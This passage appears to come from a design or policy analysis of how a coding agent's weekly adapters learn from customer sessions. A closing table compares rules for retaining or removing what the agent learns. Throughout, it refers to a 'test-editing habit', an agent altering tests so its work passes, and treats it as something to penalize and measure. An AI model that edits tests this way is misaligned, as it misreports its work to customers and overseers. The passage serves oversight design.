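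The draft has drawbacks. A quarter of customers' sessions get the agent without its latest training, and each weekly adapter learns from 2,650 sessions, nearly twice as many as a week of nightly updates. The agent also can't build on what earlier adapters learned, which may remove much of the benefit of training. If so, clause 2 requires the company to go back to text. Adapters could also still influence later training, because an adapted agent may change a customer's code and a later training session may read it.

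| Rule | Phone number | Test-editing habit | Main cost | How a breach would show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Stays out of the weights | Can't grow in the weights, but can spread through notes | Weaker learning on some tasks | The weights' fingerprint changes | Habits the original model already had |
| Permanence | Stays out if the filter finds it | Stays out if a reviewer notices it | Most real sessions are unusable | Planted details appear in training files | Later objections and filter mistakes |
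| Expiry | Goes with the episode | Goes, but newer sessions can teach it again | Regular retraining and lost skills | An expired session is listed for a live adapter | Influence through later sessions |
| Removal | Goes if unlearning works | Usually stays, because nobody asks | Training and tests for every request | Somebody extracts the number | Unrequested removals and better attacks |
| Behaviour | Unaffected | Kept below a limit | Repeated testing | The rate of test edits exceeds the limit | Facts and unlisted traits |
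| Draft | Filtered, then gone by day 91 or within eight days of a request | Penalized in training and tested every week | Some sessions without an adapter, and learning that doesn't build up | The auditor's rerun or the weekly test fails | Changes left in customers' code, and unlisted traits |
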